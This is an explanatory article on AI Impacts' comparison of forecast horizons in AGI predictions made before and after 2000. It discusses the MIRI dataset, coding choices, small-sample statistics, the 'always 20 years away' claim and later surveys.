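# Have AGI timeline predictions changed since before 2000? The AI Impacts comparison

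## What did AI Impacts compare, and how did it turn statements into dates?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is a machine that can do roughly what a human mind can. People have published dates for its arrival since the 1950s, and a common complaint is that those dates never get any closer. To check this, the research group AI Impacts compared how many years away AGI was in predictions made before 2000 and in later ones. *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports little difference, apart from six statements from before 1980 that were more optimistic. The evidence is thin, since it consists of a few dozen public statements, most of them made within twenty years of one another. The result also depends a good deal on how AI Impacts selected the statements and turned them into numbers.

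Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014 to gather evidence on questions about the future of AI. The comparison probably dates from the same year, because AI Impacts' archive lists it between an entry of 23 January 2014 and the *Klein AGI Survey* of 29 December 2014. It is relevant to the old joke that AGI is always 20 years away. The joke makes a constant-horizon claim, which is that forecasters place AGI about the same number of years ahead whatever the year. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) gives the stereotype as 20 to 30 years, and others say 15 to 25. The usual explanation is that this distance suits forecasters because they get credit for working on something important and retire before anyone can check the prediction. A separate complaint is that past forecasters were unreasonably optimistic, and AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*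 (2017) presents the result mainly as evidence against that complaint.

The comparison concerns forecast horizons, meaning the number of years between a statement and the calendar year it predicts, called the predicted date. Someone who in 1970 expected AGI in 1990 and someone who in 2010 expected it in 2030 have the same forecast horizon, 20 years, though their predicted dates are 40 years apart. If forecasters had all kept predicting the same calendar year, their horizons would shrink by a year every year. If the joke is right, horizons stay the same and the predicted dates get later. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows that the dates did get later, with a median predicted date of 2024 for statements from before 2000 and 2042 for those made afterward.

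### The original collection

The data come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, which was still called the Singularity Institute in 2012. MIRI commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257, starting with Alan Turing's in 1950. Stuart Armstrong explained in *AI timeline predictions* (2012) that they defined predictions broadly enough to include philosophical arguments, such as the claim that computers cannot think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 could be "construed", in Armstrong's word, as saying when human-level AI would arrive.

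This first cut affects comparisons across decades. Armstrong noted that in the early days of computing, people were quite willing to declare AI impossible. Those declarations gave no date, so they are not among the 95. Later sceptics were more inclined to say "in a century or two", which does give a date, so their predictions stayed in. None of the collection's forecasts from before the 1990s has a horizon longer than fifty years. Some of the apparent optimism of early forecasters may come from excluding the most pessimistic of them.

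Very few of the 95 statements gave a year with a 50% probability attached. To make them comparable, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each one to a single year, which they called a "median" estimate. Armstrong, who did the coding, took the midpoint of any range and rounded down, so "2030 to 2045" would become 2037. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% likelihood, he used that year, and if a source reported the opinions of a group of experts, he used the median expert's date. Some forecasters were predicting AI below human level, and others superhuman AI. Armstrong did not adjust their dates, reasoning that the list held roughly equal numbers of each.

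That left phrases like "within thirty years" and "during this century". Suppose someone wrote "within thirty years" in 2000. Read as a range, the phrase runs from 2000 to 2030 and the midpoint rule gives 2015. Read as an end-date, it gives 2030, and the forecast horizon doubles. Armstrong read extracts from the sources and decided case by case, and he accepted that some biases would have crept in. When he released the spreadsheet, Armstrong, in *AI timeline prediction data*, put out a second copy without his own estimates and asked other people to code it for themselves, preferably after fixing their criteria in advance. (One of the entries is his own, a 2007 prediction of AI in 2207. He counted it, and added that he no longer stood by the date.)

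### From 95 entries to 65

AI Impacts took up the invitation, but first edited the list. It removed the summary results of a few large surveys because it thought a survey median and one person's public statement were different enough to study separately. It also removed duplicates and some of the predictions that the same person had made less than ten years apart. It dropped other entries because they did not seem to be about general AI, or because the way they had been collected looked biased and it saw no way to correct the bias. It then added some predictions that Wang and Potter had missed. These changes reduced the list from 95 predictions to 65. The last sheet of AI Impacts' spreadsheet lists the deleted entries, most of them with a reason.

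*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) describes a spreadsheet error behind Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts. It also reports that five people appeared at least twice in the original data: the roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the statistician I. J. Good and the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. Such repeats distort a study of horizons. Kurzweil, for example, has long held that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, and each time he repeats this he adds a data point with a shorter horizon, although his view has not changed. Grace estimated that about 30 of the 95 entries were dubious for reasons other than the expert labels.

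This large cut barely changed the results on Armstrong's coding. The median predicted date stayed at 2030, and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046. The editing still involved judgement, and AI Impacts went on adding and correcting entries afterwards, so its published figures may not match the current spreadsheet exactly. It posted its account of the dataset on 20 May 2015, and AI Impacts' wiki copy (2015) gives 10 December 2020 as the last update. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) says an earlier version was on a previous version of the site, which would explain how a comparison from 2014 could draw on it.

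### minPY and maxIY

AI Impacts also replaced the coding rule. Instead of guessing at the middle of what a forecaster meant, it asked what the statement committed the forecaster to, and recorded up to two years for each. The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year by which the statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year at which the statement implies that it is still less likely than not. Three statements of the kind AI Impacts uses as illustrations come out like this:

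| Statement | minPY | maxIY |
|---|---|---|
| "AI will arrive in about 2045" | 2045 | 2045 |
| "AI will not be here by 2080" | none | 2080 |
| "AI will obviously exist before 3000" | 3000 | none |

The first forecaster named a turning point, so both years are 2045. The second ruled out the years up to 2080 but said nothing about later ones, and might also consider AI unlikely in 2095, or forever. The third, who said "obviously before 3000", may well expect AGI in 2050, but 3000 is the only year in the statement, so 3000 goes into the spreadsheet. If this person was speaking in 2010, the recorded forecast horizon is 990 years, while the real one might be 40.

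In general, if *m* is the year in which a forecaster thinks the probability of human-level AI passes one half, then

maxIY ≤ *m* ≤ minPY

whenever both years exist and the coder has read the statement correctly. A horizon calculated from minPY is thus an upper limit on the one the forecaster had in mind. The gap can come entirely from the question. AI Impacts gives the case of a person who thinks AI more likely than not by 2020 and whom someone asks whether there will be AI in 2060. The person says yes, and the record shows 2060.

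AI Impacts used minPY, which is an upper limit, to compare early predictions with late ones. This doesn't bias the comparison if loose statements are about equally common in both periods. But if interviewers asked about distant round-numbered years more often after 2000, late horizons would look longer than they were, which could hide a real shortening. Using minPY also means that pessimists who said only "not by 2080" are missing from the graph, as are those who called AI impossible.

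Armstrong's rule has the opposite weakness. A forecaster who expects AI "in about 100 years" and another who expects it "within about 100 years" probably hold much the same opinion, but a coder who treats the second phrase as a range will record it as 50 years. Under minPY, both are 100 years. AI Impacts said that each measure could mislead in different circumstances and that it was useful to have both, without claiming that its own was better.

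The choice of rule changes the headline date more than the editing did:

| Coding | Median predicted date | Mean predicted date |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's "median", original 95 entries | 2030 | 2040 |
| Armstrong's "median", edited list | 2030 | 2046 |
| minPY, edited list | 2037 | 2067 |
| maxIY, edited list | 2033 | 2067 |

Removing about a third of the entries did not change the median, but applying the minPY rule to the remaining statements moved it by seven years. That is a large shift for a claim about a horizon of about 20 years, so horizons from the two codings are not comparable.

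The means can be set aside. AI Impacts called its mean of 2067 "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates pull it upwards. One of them is a prediction of 3012, made in 2012, which Grace (2015) left off her chart in *Update on all the AI predictions*. In a list of 65 dates, changing one from 2042 to 3012 raises the mean by about 15 years but doesn't change the median, as long as both years are on the same side of it. So the fact that both means are 2067 doesn't show that the two measures agree.

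Forecasters meant different things by "human-level AI", and no coding rule can correct for that. Grace observed that some meant a near-perfect human replica, while others meant software that could undercut a human worker without resembling one. Some required consciousness. AI Impacts quotes two contrasting answers from Alexander Kruel's interviews with AI researchers, which are among the dataset's sources. Pei Wang took the phrase to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as a human, even if its abilities differ. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do around 80% of human jobs as well as people do. The dataset records each forecast as a year, whichever definition it used. If the usual meaning changed between the 1960s and the 2000s, forecasts with the same horizon from the two periods would refer to different kinds of machine.

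### Why 2000?

AI Impacts called predictions from before 2000 "early" and those from 2000 onwards "late". It was often interested in recent predictions in particular, and 2000 seemed a fairly natural place for "recent" to begin. It says it chose the year without consciously considering the data, beyond knowing that there were plenty of predictions after it. This matters because an analyst who tries several cut-off years and keeps the one with the most striking result can make a difference appear by chance, or make one disappear.

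Dividing the predictions at 2000 is natural but not necessarily informative. The early group runs from Turing's generation to the late 1990s, so it mixes the first enthusiasts with people who had watched the field lose its funding and confidence in the 1980s. It is also small. AI Impacts' counts by occupation add up to 18 early predictors and 41 late ones. (The total is 59 rather than 65, probably because some statements had no minPY.) The late group covers a much shorter period. Wang and Potter had finished collecting by August 2012, so apart from whatever AI Impacts added later, "since 2000" here means roughly the twelve years before that.

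## Did predictions made before 2000 put human-level AI at a different distance?

Overall, predictions made before 2000 did not put human-level AI noticeably nearer or further away than later ones did, though the sample is too small to detect anything but a large difference. Some large changes also seem to have offset each other, with AI researchers probably predicting longer waits than before and futurists shorter ones.

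### The early and late curves

The main comparison uses cumulative curves, which show the share of a group who expected human-level AI within a given number of years of their prediction. Suppose five people predict human-level AI in 10, 20, 20, 40 and 100 years. Their curve reaches 20% at 10 years, 60% at 20 years and 100% at 100 years. It crosses 50% at the median, which is 20 years. A more optimistic group has a curve that rises sooner.

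In AI Impacts' comparison, the shares of early and late forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differ by at most about 15 percentage points. AI Impacts says a gap this large is "fairly likely by chance, according to our unpublished calculations". The group sizes on its dataset page allow a rough check. With 18 early forecasters, each accounts for 5.6 points, so the gap amounts to fewer than three people.

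A standard way to compare two such curves is the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest gap between them. If 18 early and 41 late forecasters were random samples from the same population, the gap would exceed

1.36 × √((18 + 41) / (18 × 41)) ≈ 0.38

only about 5% of the time. The curves would have to be about 38 points apart to differ significantly at the usual 5% level, and 15 is nowhere near that. By the same approximation, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 15 points more than nine times in ten. AI Impacts' unpublished calculation was therefore very probably right. (These figures are rough approximations from the group sizes and don't come from AI Impacts. The test is also less exact when many forecasters choose the same round numbers, as they do here.)

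A test on so few people would often miss large differences too. Suppose that, among all the people who might have made such forecasts, 30% of the early ones and 60% of the late ones expected AI within 20 years. Samples of 18 and 41 would still show a gap below the 38-point threshold more often than not. The two curves are closer together than chance usually puts them, so a real gap of 30 points is less likely but still possible.

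AI Impacts also found a correlation of 0.13 between the date of a prediction and its horizon. This means that later forecasters tended to give longer horizons, but the relationship is very weak, and the date accounts for less than 2% of the variation in horizons. A rough 95% interval, estimated here from the count of 59 forecasts and not given by AI Impacts, runs from about −0.13 to 0.37. The data are therefore compatible with horizons that shortened slightly, stayed the same or lengthened moderately.

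Much of even the 0.13 correlation may come from the forecast of the year 3012, if AI Impacts included it in the calculation, because a horizon of 1,000 years late in the data raises the correlation. AI Impacts put little weight on the correlation as a guide to long-run trends, since so many of the predictions were recent.

### The six forecasts from before 1980

All six forecasts from before 1980 had horizons below the dataset's median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is 0.5⁶, or the 1.6% that AI Impacts reports. AI Impacts concluded that these forecasts were probably systematically more optimistic than later ones.

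That conclusion is plausible, but the 1.6% figure overstates the evidence for it. The figure is one-sided, and six forecasts all above the median would have been just as striking. Counting both possibilities doubles the probability to 3.1%. AI Impacts also gives no reason, fixed in advance, for cutting the data at 1980. Choosing a cutoff after noticing a few low points at the left of a chart tends to produce a small probability.

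The exact cutoff year probably didn't matter much here, because a reader who redrew the chart in Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions* noticed a gap in the forecasts from about 1978 to about 1994. A cutoff of 1985 would probably have selected the same six forecasts.

More seriously, a single entry could change the result. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, tracked down many of the original statements. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes four by I. J. Good. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". In 1962 he gave the year 1978, and in 1970 he gave 1994, plus or minus ten years. These horizons are all well under 30 years. But in 1965 he wrote that an ultraintelligent machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. The minPY rule would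 turn that into the year 2000, a horizon of 35 years.

AI Impacts' ten-year rule for repeated predictions would have kept at most two of Good's four. If the 1965 statement had been one of the six, only five would have been below the median. The probability of getting at least five out of six by chance is 7 in 64, or 11%, so few people would find that result remarkable.

The calculation also treats the six forecasts as independent, which is doubtful because they came from a small group of pioneers who knew one another's opinions. Marvin Minsky said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and added that he believed Herbert Simon and his colleagues agreed. If the six forecasts amount to only four independent opinions, the probability rises from 1.6% to 6.3%.

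Some of the best-known early forecasts are also less clear than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage, though, he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in several kinds of work, including face-to-face services, and Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it. Darrach nevertheless appears as a predictor in MIRI's original data, according to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*

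The data omit some sceptics because they gave no date, including Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser notes that most early publications on AI don't include a prediction of when it will arrive, and that optimists may have had more reason to write about it.

The early optimism was probably real among the pioneers who published dates. Muehlhauser read several histories of AI and got the impression that some of the first researchers expected human-level AI within a couple of decades. But the much larger Michie survey of 1972 found longer timelines, so this optimism shouldn't be attributed to computer scientists in general.

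The six forecasts make up a third of the early group. If all six were optimistic and the early curve still stayed close to the late one, the other twelve early forecasters must have been less optimistic than average. Since the largest gap between the curves is about 15 points, at most about five of those twelve can have had horizons below 30 years. The pre-2000 group therefore combines short horizons from the first decades of AI with longer ones from the 1980s and 1990s.

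### Later dates from different people

The early and late groups had similar horizons, so the late group's predicted dates were later, with a median 18 years after the early group's. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) looked at a chart by Grace that combined individual predictions with surveys, and estimated by eye that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year.

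The medians moved by very different amounts for forecasters in different occupations. AI Impacts sorted forecasters by their apparent research area, using "AGI" for people working specifically on general intelligence and "AI" for other AI researchers. It warned that the early figures were noisy.

| Group | Early forecasters | Early median minPY | Late forecasters | Late median minPY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
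| AGI researchers | 0 | none | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 7 | 1988 | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 8 | 2031 | 6 | 2030 |
| Others | 3 | 2036 | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 18 | 2024 | 41 | 2042 |

The median date AI researchers predicted for human-level AI moved by 63 years, from 1988 to 2051. Part of this is the passage of time, because the early AI researchers in the dataset mostly wrote well before 2000. AI Impacts didn't publish horizons by occupation, but they can be roughly estimated. If the typical early AI researcher wrote around 1965 and the typical late one around 2010, 45 of the 63 years are the gap between when the two groups wrote. The remaining 18 years would be a real lengthening of the horizon, from about 23 years to about 41.

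The futurists' median prediction barely changed, from 2031 in the early group to 2030 in the late group. The late predictions were made perhaps ten years afterwards, so the futurists' horizons must have shortened by about that much. If these estimates are roughly right, AI researchers were more optimistic than futurists before 2000 and less optimistic afterwards. These changes in opposite directions could largely cancel when AI Impacts pooled everyone.

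The mix of people also changed, with AGI researchers largely replacing futurists. AI Impacts classified nobody in the early group as an AGI researcher, but AGI researchers made up almost a third of the late group. Their median date was 18 years earlier than that of other AI researchers, so without them the late median would have been later. Futurists fell from 44% of the forecasters to 15%. Armstrong, who reanalysed the edited data for AI Impacts, called it "incredibly sparse", but he thought AGI researchers and futurists had fairly similar expectations. Together the two groups made up 44% of the early forecasters and 46% of the late ones.

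It would be better to compare early and late predictions from the same type of forecaster, but the samples are too small. With 7 early and 16 late AI researchers, the two cumulative distributions would have to differ by about 60 percentage points somewhere to reach the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's threshold for significance.

### A small circle of forecasters

Muehlhauser's main criticism in 2016 was that the forecasts came from too few kinds of people. He sorted AI Impacts' 65 forecasts by where they had come from:

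| Source of the forecasts | Number |
|---|---|
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close circle of futurists that emerged in the 1990s | 18 |
| Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011–2012 | 23 |
| Other | 19 |

Muehlhauser's page lists 29 "other" forecasts, but that would bring the total to 75. The correct number must be 19, which also fits his statement that the first three categories make up about 70% of the collection.

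He found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, so the early group barely covers those two decades. Two were by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the human brain's. Combined with AI Impacts' counts, his finding means that at least nine of the 18 early forecasts date from 1993 to 1999. The comparison is therefore largely between the 1990s and the following twelve years, although it seems to set half a century of opinion against the years after 2000.

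The missing decades matter because opinion probably changed during them. Muehlhauser's impression is that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the failure of the first forecasts. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's decisions on one narrow task. Researchers who had become more pessimistic seem to have stopped publishing dates, so their pessimism doesn't appear in a collection of published dates. If someone had interviewed AI researchers in 1980 as Kruel did in 2011, the early group might well have had longer horizons, and horizons might then appear to have shortened after 2000.

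Another problem with the late group is that up to 23 of its 41 forecasts came from Kruel's interviews, all within about two years. He interviewed a varied group, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, but asked them more or less the same questions. Most early forecasters, by contrast, had chosen to publish a date, and people who volunteer a forecast are more likely to have something exciting to say. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates on the order of a decade later than public statements by similar people. The interviews may therefore have lengthened the late group's horizons and hidden some shortening among people who volunteered their forecasts.

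The 1990s futurists' forecasts almost certainly fall on both sides of the year 2000, since the early group is too small to contain all 18. Many of these futurists discussed transhumanism and the technological singularity with one another on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. If the same circle made many of the forecasts in both periods, the similar horizons aren't surprising. That overlap would also make the 59 forecasts less informative than 59 independent ones. If they were equivalent to only half as many independent forecasts, the threshold for a significant gap would rise from 38 points to about 54.

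This circle may be so prominent because of how MIRI's contractors searched. MIRI had created the website LessWrong, which published most of Kruel's interviews, and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been very active on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suspected that people from another network, such as machine learning researchers, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. In his own reading, he found several forecasts that qualified for the collection but weren't in it.

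## Is AGI "always 20 years away" in these data, and what would that show?

The joke combines two claims, that forecast horizons cluster around 20 years and that the cluster stays there as the decades pass. Either could be true without the other. If everyone in the collection had written in 2010 and predicted AGI for 2030, the forecasts would cluster perfectly, but we couldn't tell whether the cluster moves over time. MIRI's collection contains some evidence of a cluster. Testing whether it moves requires comparing early and late predictions, and the correlation of 0.13 and largest gap of 15 points in that comparison do not rule out a moderate change.

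### The cluster

Armstrong and Sotala found a horizon of 16 to 25 years in 21 of the 62 predictions they attributed to experts (34%) and in 13 of the other 33 (39%). Together that is 34 of 95, or 36%. They called the expert figure "weak evidence" that experts prefer this range.

Later descriptions of the same data were less cautious. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, described "a strong tendency" to predict AI within 15 to 25 years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, refer to a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias" and credit early expert surveys with revealing it. Their source is the 2014 paper, whose data are mostly individual public statements. (Elsewhere in the report they do warn that the dataset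 is limited.)

To judge whether 36% is a lot, suppose as a rough benchmark that the number of predictions fell by the same proportion with each extra year of horizon. Whatever that proportion was, less than a fifth of the predictions would have horizons of 16 to 25 years. The actual share is nearly twice that, so Armstrong's figures do contain a bump in that range.

Some of the bump probably comes from how the predictions were coded. Armstrong's midpoint rule could turn "within 40 years" and "within 50 years" into horizons of 20 and 25 years, which fall inside the window. Repeated predictions also contribute. Any restatement of Kurzweil's 2029 forecast between 2004 and 2013 has a horizon of 16 to 25 years, so it counts as support for the "always 20 years away" joke even though he has kept to one date.

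AI Impacts found weak evidence that people tend to predict that AI is about 20 years away, and little evidence that a bias was responsible.

A rival idea, the Maes–Garreau law, is that people predict AI just before their own deaths, in time for it to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, proposed it in 2007. The data don't support it. Armstrong and Sotala estimated the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates were within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and forecast horizon, whereas the law implies that older forecasters would have much shorter horizons. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* suggests that the law might still apply to uploading a mind into a computer, which would save someone from death more directly than human-level AI would. The researcher Pattie Maes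 reportedly found such a pattern in predictions of uploading, but nobody kept the data.

### The "expert" column

Armstrong and Sotala thought the evidence was "more damning" when they compared experts with non-experts. The two groups' horizons looked almost identical, which suggested that experts were guessing in much the same way as journalists and amateurs.

In May 2016, Grace pointed out that the published dataset didn't record who was an expert. It did record how people had reached their predictions, and it labeled 62 predictions "expert authority", the same as the number of supposed experts. The label seems to have covered both experts who relied on their intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on the opinions of experts. As a result, the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Ben Goertzel counted as non-experts, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an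 expert. The five people with repeated entries, including Kurzweil, were in both groups.

Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding between him and his co-author about what the coding meant. He added that Grace could find it only because they had published their data.

Armstrong then produced replacement figures from AI Impacts' edited list, using its minPY dates and its four occupational groups:

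| Group | Horizon of 10–25 years | Horizon over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The overall figure is again 36%, but this is a coincidence, because Armstrong had widened the window from ten years to about fifteen and both the list and the coding had changed. If predictions simply became less common at longer horizons, as in the benchmark above, up to about a third could fall in the wider window. The edited data therefore contain hardly any clustering overall.

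Armstrong thought that every group except "others" still clearly favoured 10 to 25 years. That is reasonable for AGI researchers and futurists, but doubtful for other AI researchers, because predictions spread smoothly over time could also put 27% in that range. The groups are also so small that a few different answers would change the pattern. The percentages are consistent with 7 of 13 AGI researchers, 7 of 15 futurists, 6 of 22 other AI researchers and 1 of 8 others.

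The correction removes the finding that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, and the inference that expertise adds nothing. It also removes the version in the 2014 paper, where Armstrong and colleagues reported standard deviations of 26 and 27 years for the two groups. The remaining comparison is between predictions that rest on expert authority and predictions that don't. Grace didn't find their similarity surprising, because whether people give reasons on a particular occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil's date is much the same whether or not he mentions hardware trends.

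The original count of 34 in 95 still stands because it doesn't depend on the labels, though the problems with coding and repeats still apply. Sotala also defended the broader conclusion that experts are poor at predicting when AI will arrive. Experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and research on expertise suggests that it is very hard to develop in this subject. These are good reasons to distrust any one forecast. But the wide disagreement also counts against the simple form of the joke, because people who all habitually said "20 years" would agree with one another. Almost two-thirds of the original predictions were outside the 16-to-25-year window.

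### Failed predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also argued that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as earlier ones that had failed. By 2012, the dates of 15 predictions in their collection had passed without human-level AI. Most of these were made before the "AI winter", the field's slump in the 1980s and 1990s. The 15 failed predictions had horizons much like those of the collection as a whole.

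AI Impacts replied that failed predictions are not a fair sample of past predictions, because short ones fail first. For example, suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person predicts AI in 10 years, another in 20 and another in 30, and that there is still no AI by the end of 2010.

| Horizon | Predictions made | Failed by the end of 2010 | Years when the failed ones were made |
|---|---|---|---|
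| 10 years | 4 | 3 | 1980, 1990, 2000 |
| 20 years | 4 | 2 | 1980, 1990 |
| 30 years | 4 | 1 | 1980 |

Half of the failed predictions have a horizon of 10 years, compared with a third of all predictions. This difference arose without any change in forecasting habits.

For the failures to match the total, the total would also have to split 3:2:1. The nine predictions from 1980 to 2000 are three of each length. The totals would become 9, 6 and 3 if forecasters in 2010 added six predictions for 10 years, three for 20 and none for 30. So in this example the failures match the total only if the forecasters of 2010 are much more optimistic than their predecessors. If the match Armstrong and Sotala saw is real, it is evidence that horizons shortened.

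AI Impacts acknowledged that this conflicts with its direct comparison, in which early and late predictions had similar horizons. It also accepted that, if earlier methods failed, this similarity is some reason to doubt current methods.

The conflict is probably not serious, because 15 failures are too few to reliably show a match or a mismatch. In the example's proportions, unchanged habits would produce seven or eight failures at 10 years, five at 20 and two or three at 30. An even split would be five of each, which would be hard to distinguish from that on a small bar chart. The selection effect is also weaker for the oldest predictions. A forecast from 1965 would have failed by 2012 unless its horizon was longer than 47 years. AI Impacts was right that the original inference doesn't work, but the opposite inference, that horizons shortened, isn't strong either. The direct comparison is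 better evidence because it includes early predictions whether or not they have failed.

### Would a constant horizon make the forecasts worthless?

If forecasters really had predicted AGI in about 20 years in 1970, 1990 and 2010, they would seem to have learned nothing from four decades of research, including that AI had not arrived. AI Impacts accepts that similar predictions over time are some evidence that people aren't using information about the world. Forecasters may also have a motive to choose a date that far away, because it falls safely after they retire.

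AI Impacts considers the evidence for this motive weak, and Grace listed the complaint about a 20-year bias among several that seemed weak to her. The data on age also count slightly against it. If forecasters chose dates that fell after their own retirement, a 35-year-old would need a date about 30 years away and a 60-year-old only about five, so older forecasters should have shorter horizons. The correlation between age and horizon is close to zero.

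Muehlhauser suggested an explanation that doesn't require self-interest. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may default to somewhere between 10 and 50 years. Less than 10 seems too soon when there is no clear path to the technology, and more than 50 seems overconfident unless they have a specific obstacle in mind. He proposed checking this against old forecasts of other technologies, such as space flight, self-driving cars and quantum computers. If people had also put those 10 to 50 years away, decade after decade, the AI forecasts would seem to reflect this default more than a judgement about AI.

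AI Impacts' main reply is that a constant horizon can be reasonable. Some prior distributions, meaning the probabilities that someone assigns to different dates before seeing further evidence, look the same after time has passed. The standard example is an exponential distribution, in which the chance of AI arriving is the same every year, provided that it hasn't arrived already. If that yearly chance is *p*, the probability of still having no AI after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. For a forecaster whose median is 30 years away,

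(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.5, so *p* = 1 − 0.5^(1/30) ≈ 0.023

or 2.3% a year. In 1980 this forecaster's median date is 2010. There is a 63% chance that 2000 arrives without AI, so that outcome would be no great surprise. In 2000 the probability of going another 30 years without AI is again (1 − *p*)³⁰, or one half, and the median date is now 2030. The forecaster has moved the date back by 20 years without changing any belief about how likely AI is in a given year.

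This works only for the exponential distribution. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* noted that with any other distribution, the fact that AI hasn't arrived changes what to expect next. For example, if 2050 passes without AGI, someone who had thought it likely by then might conclude that it needs much more advanced technology than they had thought.

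The forecaster also has to be certain of the 2.3%, and it is hard to see how anyone could be. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, used a related model without assuming that certainty. The model treats each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown probability of producing AGI (Epoch AI, *Grokking semi-informative priors*). Each year without AGI makes lower values of that probability more credible.

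The effect can be large. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of AI arriving is equally likely to be 5% or 1%. The median arrival date is then about 28 years away. After 20 years without AI, the probability that the true figure is 5% has fallen from 50% to about 30%, and the median is about 41 years away. A forecaster who is unsure of the odds and learns only that AI has not yet arrived should therefore give longer horizons over time. The horizon would stay the same only if encouraging news offset the wait.

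That is possible, since AI did make progress, but good and bad news would have had to balance for decades by coincidence. The exponential defence needs no such coincidence, but it assumes that the forecaster learned nothing from AI's progress. The yearly chance must have stayed at 2.3% through both the collapse of the 1980s and the enormous growth in computing power. Such a forecaster is consistent, but their forecast in 2000 would contain no more information about AI than their forecast in 1980. It is also doubtful that this describes the people in MIRI's collection, since AI researchers' horizons probably lengthened while futurists' shortened.

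More recent forecasters have reacted to events. Sarma and colleagues report that the median AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, fell from 50 years away in 2020 to under ten by 2025, although its definition of AGI is easier to meet than many. Horizons have also shrunk in repeated surveys of AI researchers. Sarma and colleagues still leave open whether the old pattern has ended, because the median date in a 2023 survey was 2047, 24 years away and so within the usual range. But the median in a similar survey a year earlier was 38 years away, so the horizon hasn't been constant, even though it fell to near 20.

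## Do surveys from 1972 to 2026 show the same pattern?

Surveys mostly show the same pattern until the early 2010s. In most surveys from that period, the typical respondent expected human-level AI in roughly 25 to 50 years, with no clear trend, which fits AI Impacts' finding that forecast horizons had changed little. Later surveys fit that finding much less well. In a large survey of AI researchers that AI Impacts repeats with nearly identical questions, the horizon fell from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023.

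### People who volunteer a date

Surveys are a separate test because most forecasts in the MIRI dataset come from people who chose to publish them. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why such people may be unusually optimistic. Someone who expects AI in ten years has a more urgent reason to write about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably find the first person's book more interesting. Some long forecasts also go unrecorded. Suppose ten people write books about life in 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. The others will describe a world without AI, which nobody will record as a prediction.

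MIRI's original list had a similar problem. It included Kurzweil's bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but not Kapor's bet that none would. Surveys reduce these problems because everyone answers the same question. They also take little effort to answer and are usually anonymous, so people with dramatic views have less reason to take part in one than to write a book.

To estimate the size of the effect, AI Impacts compared survey medians with the medians for similar people in the MIRI dataset. Three of its comparisons use Kruel's interviews, a poll at the AGI-09 conference on general intelligence, and a 2005 survey by William Bainbridge of people interested in technology:

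| Survey | Survey median | Median of comparable statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel (AI researchers) | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
| AGI-09 | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | 23 years later |

The AGI researchers whom Kruel interviewed gave dates two years earlier than those in the comparable statements, and three other surveys fell within the expected range. AI Impacts bases its estimate of a roughly ten-year gap on these comparisons, though it has also put the gap at zero to two decades.

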